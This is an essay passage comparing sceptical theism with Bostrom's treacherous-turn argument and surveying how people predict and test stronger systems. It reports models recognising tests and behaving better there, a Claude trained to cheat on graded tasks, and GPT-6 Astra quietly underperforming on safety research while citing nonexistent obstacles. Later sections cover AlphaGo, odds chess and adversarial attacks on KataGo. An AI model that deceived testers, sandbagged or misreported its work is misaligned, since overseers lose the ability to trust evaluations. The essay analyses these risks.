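Danaher gives the example of someone who finds a small child tied to a tree in a wood, bleeding and close to death. Nearly everyone thinks the person should free the child and call an ambulance. But a sceptical theist holds that, for all we know, such suffering is necessary for a greater good, and also believes that God could have stepped in already and hasn't. Scott Sehon argues that a sceptical theist should have no confidence in any of their judgements about when to allow suffering, a state critics call moral paralysis.

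An obvious reply is that rescuing the child might serve a hidden purpose just as easily as leaving the child there, so the unknown goods cancel out and we should act on the reasons we know. This is a sensible way to decide under ignorance, but it creates a problem for the sceptical theist. If the unknown goods cancel out for the child, they should roughly cancel out for the fawn too, and then its suffering probably was bad on balance, as Rowe said.

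Critics also argue that sceptical theists can't trust what God tells them. If God may have hidden reasons for letting a fawn burn, God may also have them for putting falsehoods in scripture. In a summary for IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technology, Danaher credits this argument to Erik Wielenberg and Stephen Law. Rob Lovering goes further and argues that sceptical theism undermines every case for God's existence, because each relies on some claim about what God would do. Defenders have replied to these charges, and Danaher doesn't judge whether they succeed.

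### A machine that behaves well while it is weak

Many people respond to warnings about superintelligence by proposing to test it first. Engineers would keep the machine in a sealed environment that simulates real situations, run many trials, and release it only if it behaved well in all of them.

Bostrom's objection is the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues other goals once it is strong. An AI with goals that we would oppose has an instrumental reason to behave well until our opposition no longer matters. It might also pretend to be less capable than it is. In one of Bostrom's variations, it lets its programmers shut it down because it expects them to build a successor with similar goals.

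Danaher argues that sceptical theists reason the same way about God. In both cases, someone proposes to judge a powerful mind by what we can observe, and someone else replies that the mind is too far ahead of us for appearances to settle the matter.

Danaher admits that the cases differ. God is supposed to be as intelligent and powerful as possible, while a machine need only be far ahead of us. Theists also believe that God made nearly everything we see, so all of it is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas a machine under test has made almost nothing. Sceptical theists doubt that apparent evil counts against God's goodness, while Bostrom doubts that a machine's apparently good behaviour shows that its goals are good. Danaher adds that doubts about God affect a believer's whole view of reality, but doubts about machines affect only our dealings with machines.

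### Absurd, or much more alarming

Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from the comparison and doesn't choose between them.

One objection is that the idea of a treacherous turn is absurd. If good behaviour is no evidence of good goals, a machine we already use might be hiding its intelligence and waiting for its chance. In 2015, Danaher gave Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson as examples. Engineers routinely draw conclusions from tests and are usually right. Danaher compares Bostrom's doubt with David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which everyone rightly ignores in daily life.

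The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right but should be more worried. If we couldn't tell when a machine had begun to deceive us, we should stop all AI research and hope that no machine has reached that point yet. Even a machine that benefited us wouldn't be reassuring, since the benefits might be part of a longer plan. Danaher thinks the limited evidence from a sealed test somewhat favours this conclusion over the other.

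Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI risk, replied on Google Plus that the examples were unfair to Bostrom. He said we can be confident that no existing project has reached this point, because we know a lot about how the systems work. Danaher conceded in his IEET summary that he had pushed the point too far, but still thought we would have little idea what to look for in a more advanced machine. Sotala's reply was good for Watson, but it is weaker for today's models, because developers train them and understand much less about how they work inside.

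Bostrom gives a particular reason for distrusting one kind of evidence, whereas Hume's doubt applies to every inference from past to future, so the comparison with Hume doesn't seem right. The sun rises whether or not we watch it. A closer comparison is a restaurant kitchen, which the staff have a reason to clean before an announced inspection. The inspector learns less than they would from a surprise visit, but it is still possible to learn about kitchens.

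Danaher also gives too little support for the alarming conclusion. If a machine could fake good behaviour, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of good goals, but it isn't evidence of bad ones. Someone with strong independent reasons to trust the machine would still have them.

### What ten passed tests are worth

Some invented numbers make the disagreement more exact. Suppose a machine is either well disposed or ill disposed towards us, and we begin with even odds. A well-disposed machine passes a certain test 90% of the time and an ill-disposed one passes 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds in favour of good intentions by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After ten independent passes the odds are

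$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^{10} \approx 58 \text{ to } 1$$

A failure would lower the odds in the machine's favour more than a pass raises them. It would multiply the odds by 0.1/0.4, or one quarter, so nine passes and one failure would leave them at about 10 to 1.

Now suppose the ill-disposed machine is better at imitating the other.

| Ill-disposed machine passes | Odds of good intentions after ten passes |
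|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 58 to 1 |
| 80% of the time | 3.2 to 1 |
| 89% of the time | 1.1 to 1 |
| 90% of the time | 1 to 1 |

If a machine with bad intentions could perfectly imitate one with good intentions, passing even a million tests would not change the odds that its intentions were good. This follows from Wykstra's condition, under which a test is evidence of good intentions only if the results would probably look different when the machine's intentions were bad.

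The calculation also treats the ten tests as independent. Suppose one ill-disposed machine in ten is a perfect imitator and the other nine pass each test 60% of the time. Ten passes then give odds of a little under 9 to 1 instead of 58 to 1. More tests can't raise the odds above 10 to 1, because they weed out only the imperfect imitators.

Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine with bad goals be skilled enough to imitate one with good goals, with few or no mistakes. The machine's mind doesn't have to be unknowable. People who fear a treacherous turn can therefore consistently trust a kitchen inspection, or a test on a machine too simple to deceive anyone. Bergmann's principles imply a deeper ignorance, in which we have no basis for estimating how likely hidden goods are, and this ignorance threatens a believer with paralysis.

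How much evidence we need depends on the stakes. Odds of 58 to 1 leave a 1.7% chance that the machine is ill disposed. That might be acceptable for a program that sorts post, but hardly for one that could take control of everything. Danaher suggests that a 5% or 10% risk may be enough to justify concern when humanity's survival is at stake, and notes that Bostrom's argument doesn't rely on vanishingly small probabilities.

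To imitate good behaviour without error, a machine would have to know what its testers count as good. It would also have to recognise tests, or else behave well everywhere until it was strong enough to stop. The second option would require it to judge its own strength correctly, and people would get the good behaviour they wanted until it stopped. A machine is also unlikely to become an expert deceiver in one step. Bostrom accepts that there may be a brief period when it has only just realised that deception would help it, though he thinks it might quickly learn to hide that realisation.

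### Whether models can recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured one of these skills directly in *EvalDetectBench*. They assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 language models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1.

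The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. In each of the three companies' families, the newest model did best. Even a model scoring 0.89 would put about one pair in nine in the wrong order.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how well a model would notice unprompted that it was being tested, because they asked it directly. This assumes the model answered honestly, which they didn't test. A model could hide its ability to recognise tests by deliberately giving wrong answers, so the treacherous turn is a problem for this study too.

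Newer models are probably better at recognising tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

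### Better in tests, and worse in tests

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of tests meant to show whether models behave as intended.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the example that looks most like Bostrom's fear. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model, released in 2025, often recognised tests and then behaved unusually well. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal signals that accompanied this recognition, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

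Anthropic doubts that the model was trying to deceive anyone. It suggests that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent in its reasoning, much as people think harder about honesty when someone asks about it. Both explanations predict better behaviour in tests than elsewhere. We can therefore conclude from the gap that the tests made the model look somewhat too good, but we can infer little about why.

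OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar real coding sessions. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A model that was behaving well just for the test would have respected them more often there.

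The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which called for the opposite behaviour, it succeeded 23% of the time. These models were apparently trying to pass the test but often misjudged what it was testing. The test cases only approximately matched the real sessions, so the exact size of the gap between the two is uncertain.

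A test that scores every model too low can still show which ones behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that models with higher scores in this test also tended to do better in real use.

Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on ethical questions unrelated to grades. It would do things it otherwise refused to do if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. This is the reverse of a treacherous turn, because the model misbehaved when it was told its work would be graded.

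### Work left undone without a word

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and citing obstacles that didn't exist when they asked it for help with safety research. This failure has more to do with apparent inability than with apparent goodness. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the report at length.

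OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content and differed only in names, comments and documentation, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. One version presented the work as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

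Open refusals explained only a little of the difference. The gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed them, and 4.7 after it also removed attempts in which the model explicitly decided in its written reasoning to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every attempt in which the model expressed even a brief ethical doubt in that reasoning. This links the difference to ethical doubts but doesn't prove that they caused it.

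OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or trying to hold back safety research as part of a plan. It thinks the simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious about work that looked dubious, such as teaching other models to misbehave. When OpenAI added instructions to be careful, the gap grew by half, which fits that explanation. OpenAI can't rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

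Someone who saw only the safety version of the task would have wrongly concluded that Astra couldn't do any better, since it did better on the same task when it was described differently. This isn't an example of a treacherous turn, because the comparison was between two descriptions of a task rather than between a test and real use.

It also points out that a machine is easier to test than God. Nobody can rerun the forest fire with one detail changed to see whether God would save the fawn, but OpenAI could give Astra the same work under another name and measure how its behaviour differs, without first determining the model's goals.

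A perfect imitator would show no such difference. To escape notice on these pairs, it would have to do the safety research as well as it does the other work, and then the researchers would have what they asked for. The danger comes when nobody can stop the machine any more, because imitation then stops being worthwhile. Testers can't safely create that situation, so they have to simulate it, and the machines they most need to test may be the best at recognising a simulation.

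## How people have fared at predicting stronger players and systems

People have played superhuman chess programs for decades and superhuman Go programs since 2016, and AI systems have recently begun to produce proofs that no human had found. Some people made forecasts beforehand, so we can check how accurate they were.

### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

In March 2016 Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, played five games of Go against AlphaGo. He had predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1.

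Lee's forecast was reasonable for the version of AlphaGo whose games he had seen. That version had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five months earlier, and it was probably weaker than Lee. But Google DeepMind had kept training the program. DeepMind's later ratings put the version that played Lee about 600 Elo points above the one that played Fan, which would give it an expected score of 97% against the older version.

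Few outsiders did better. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that some researchers had claimed computers would never beat the best Go players. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, said experts had thought such a win was ten years away. Our club player can predict a loss to Stockfish from decades of results, but before the match nobody had seen the new AlphaGo play anyone of Lee's strength.

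AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became famous because it went against what Go teachers tell their pupils. Google DeepMind explains that AlphaGo combined a search with two neural networks. One selected moves, and its training began with thousands of expert games, while the other predicted the winner. Fan Hui says on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose move 37.

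This figure is an estimate of what humans would do, though people often quote it to show how unpredictable AlphaGo was. An observer who expected AlphaGo to play like a top professional would have been badly wrong about move 37 but right about many ordinary moves. Move 37 is a single move, remembered because it was surprising, so we can't use it to estimate how often that observer would have been wrong.

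In the fourth game, AlphaGo gave Lee's 78th move about the same one in ten thousand chance of being played, and went on to lose. So a stronger player can also fail to predict a weaker one.

### Starting without a knight or a rook

People can predict that the chess engine Stockfish will beat a human on equal terms. "Odds" games, in which the engine starts without one or more of its pieces, are more informative because they show how large a head start a strong human needs. Volunteers for Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, have built special versions of it for these games.

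In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the engine Leela Chess Zero 7–3 when it played without a knight. By December its volunteers had trained a network specially for these games, which beat Awonder Liang 9½–4½, although his rating was almost the same as Navara's, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Anyone who had predicted the December result from the March one would have made the same mistake as Lee Sedol.

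The humans' thinking time matters as much as the missing piece. The table combines scores from Blass (2025), in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

| Missing piece | Human's time | Opponents | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 8½–½ |
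| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, a former US champion | 3½–4½ |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | 44½–14½ |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating about 2170 | 22–9 |

The engine moved quickly even in the slow games. From the two rook results, the Leela Chess Zero project calculates that the engine performed like a player rated about 2900 when the humans had to hurry and about 2300 when they didn't. A forecast that ignored the time limit could therefore be wrong by about 600 points.

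Even someone who knows an engine's strength can misjudge how much a head start will help. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, lost 14–2 to the engine Leela when it started without a knight, then 9½–4½ when it started without a rook. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more difference and was surprised to lose. By the Elo formula, the scores correspond to opponents 340 and 130 points stronger than him, so the rook handicap helped him by about 200 points more than the knight handicap. This estimate is rough because he played only 30 games and the engine had faster hardware in the second match.

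The engine wins these games partly by avoiding exchanges. As Kaufman puts it, being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. The more pieces remain, the more chances the human has to overlook something. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds games, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the engine may even sacrifice more pawns to do it.

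In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could make a winning score over 30 games when its engine gave up a queen and the human gave up only a knight. On the usual beginner's scale, a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight three. Several grandmasters failed, and nobody succeeded until the organisers allowed an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong then won 20–14, according to the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

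These results show that a theoretically winning advantage is real, but that a player who starts with one can still usually lose to a much stronger opponent. In Jerusalem, all five human wins with an extra rook came from players who scored at least 97% on a computer measure of accuracy, while some who scored 90% to 92% lost. By Leela Chess Zero's estimates, a player rated about 2400 would break even in slow games with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. These bounded predictions are useful because anyone can test them by organising a match.

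### Teaching world champions to predict AlphaZero

Most of this evidence concerns results, but *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) in effect measured how well people predict a stronger player's moves and whether they can improve. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

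The researchers looked inside AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that were stronger in the line of play it chose than in the lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept. To see whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on new ones. They discarded concepts they could reconstruct equally well from human grandmasters' games.

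Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions without any explanation in words, and then tried new positions that used the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
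| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players matched AlphaZero's move 25% of the time before studying and 47% afterwards. They would surely do better in ordinary positions, because the researchers had picked ones where even two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, the displaced pawn left Black's king exposed enough for White to sacrifice the queen, which would have lost without the pawn move. Someone who knew every rule and principle involved could still miss how they combined.

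In Schut and colleagues' study, the players' scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study was small and had no comparison group, and the researchers accept that some of the improvement may have come from priming the players to look for strange moves.

The study is evidence that humans can learn some of what a superhuman chess player knows. It can't show that they could learn all of it, because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn. That step removed 97.6% of the candidates, though many of those were probably useless or already familiar. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games.

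### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

A forecast based on ratings assumes that the next opponent will play roughly like the previous ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that broke this assumption, an adversary program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

The adversary's play looks weak, but it lures KataGo into forming a ring around a small group of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo detects the danger too late and loses the whole ring. The adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that was well above human strength. An improved adversary could win even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

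Most people who lose to KataGo could have made a well-calibrated forecast of their next hundred games against it, but the same forecast would have been wrong for anyone who knew the trick for beating it. KataGo's rating accurately summarized its games against ordinary opponents but contained no information about its games against someone who knew the trick.

A novice can learn to avoid the trap, so the weakness should have been easy to repair once people knew about it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, checking each repaired program against both the old adversary and new ones.

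KataGo's developer had already tried one of these repairs, adding positions from the trick to the program's training. This protected it well against the original adversary. But a new adversary that used a larger ring won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

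Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning method and the defender trained against it. The final defender nearly always beat the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defender, won 81% of its games when the defender searched a modest number of positions. The researchers also built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, and attackers could beat it with the ring too.

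A person who understood the ring trick could have predicted, with fair accuracy, that some new version of it would still work against these superhuman programs after each repair. Few people could have predicted this from the programs' strength alone. But to find the trick, the researchers needed a copy of KataGo that would play as many games as they liked and learn nothing from them. They wouldn't have that opportunity with a machine that detected what they were doing, or one they could face only once.

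### Guessing how many steps ahead someone thinks

People also have to predict others who may be cleverer than they are. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), the economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta had students play a game in which two players each secretly name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. If they name the same number, both get 10 extra, and a player who names exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra.

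Twenty is the obvious starting point. If you expect the other player to name 20, you should name 19 and collect 39 tokens. If you expect them to have worked that out, you should name 18, and so on. A lower number therefore suggests that a player has thought through more steps, or expects the other player to have done so.

Some students knew whether their opponent studied humanities or maths and science, and others knew whether the opponent had scored high or low on a test. They tended to name lower numbers when they had reason to think their opponent was more sophisticated, and when the researchers raised the bonus for undercutting.

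People facing a cleverer opponent thus adjust in the right direction, but they can know that someone thinks further ahead without knowing where that person will stop. Suppose you can follow the chain for three steps, to 17. An opponent who correctly predicts this will name 16 and get 36 tokens, while you get 17. If you suspect this and name 15, they may have predicted that too. Naming 20 guarantees you at least 20 tokens without having to predict anything.

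### Forecasting the next AI model

AI developers regularly have to predict systems more capable than any they have. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by training much smaller models in the same way and extending the trend. The forecast was accurate, even though the largest of these models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI also accurately predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems.

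Particular abilities were harder to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, given what the person knew when they made it. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse because their answers depended more on how the bet turned out. GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

Forecasting is harder without a series of smaller models to extrapolate from. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 with what happened. The forecasters expected the best AI score on a set of difficult competition mathematics problems to reach about 13% by mid-2022, but it reached 50%. Like the experts on Go, they underestimated how soon a stronger system would arrive, which is a different mistake from misjudging what a known system will do.

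### Checking proofs that nobody predicted

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can quickly check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Much of mathematics is like this, so people can sometimes judge an answer that they could not have found or predicted.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

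Readers can accept those results without trusting the model or following its argument, but they do have to check that the Lean statement matches the claim in the manuscript, which is usually much quicker. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance.

The other results depend on human readers to check them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two used. In total, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, were withdrawn or revised, counting only the problems found almost immediately. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician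 at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs without a Lean check to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Human checking is also slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

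Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable public model, about one of the results. The model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24 Канал's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). A single reply is little evidence of how well weaker models judge stronger ones in general, but it illustrates a risk. A judge who can't check an argument may go by how plausible the claim sounds, and a correct solution to a famous problem can sound as implausible as move 37 looked.

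Before a model has written anything, we can predict that no proof accepted by Lean, a proof checker, will depend on a sign error, provided that Lean works properly. This prediction holds however good the model is at mathematics, but it doesn't cover which problems the model will solve or how.

### When the answer key is wrong

Physicists often have no equivalent of Lean. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The team asked for numerical answers that would be hard to guess and compared them with the experts' own.

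OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 each, when it could search the web and run programs. Without web search it got 46. After the final runs, an automated check showed that two questions hadn't fully specified their conventions, so Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to allow for the different conventions the models had chosen.

Experts can also make mistakes in their own solutions, which makes it hard to grade a stronger system. Suppose experts get six problems in every hundred wrong, and a model gets two others wrong. They will disagree on eight. A grader who trusts the experts will give the model 92% instead of 98%, and will be wrong about six of the eight disagreements. As the model improves, the experts' mistakes will account for a larger share of the disagreements. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a similar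 problem with existing physics tests. When experts regraded the answers, they found that the tests were faulty and that the leading models were close to the maximum score.

Experts can often settle such a dispute by reworking the calculation, because they know which answers to doubt and can follow its steps. So the model's answer is useful evidence even to people who would have predicted a different one.

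### From games and proofs to everything else

Chess outcomes are unusually easy to forecast because the rules are complete, everyone knows the goal, and engines play enough games for us to measure their strength. Lee Sedol knew the rules and goal of Go but had no current measure of AlphaGo's strength, and that was enough to make his forecast wrong. We might have none of this information about a machine acting in the wider world.

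KataGo shows that a system far better than us can still have a weakness that a person could exploit. It is much weaker evidence that some other machine has one, and no evidence that we would find it in time. The odds games show that a head start in resources, even one as large as a rook, doesn't always protect the weaker side. But nobody knows what would correspond to a rook in a dispute between people and a machine. A chess engine can regain its rook only by promoting a pawn, whereas a machine that starts without money might earn some.

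Success may not carry over even within one science. Chandra and colleagues chose problems that require researchers to extend known techniques, and point out that physicists must also build theories and decide which questions to ask. AI agents were nearly perfect at the calculations but had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, so predicting one from the test scores alone would have been premature at best.

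People can probably check a superhuman system's work best when there is a quick, reliable test, such as running software or simulating a bridge design. A government that asked a superhuman adviser to redesign its pension system would have no formal proof to check and no known answer to compare with, and it might wait thirty years to find out whether the advice was good.
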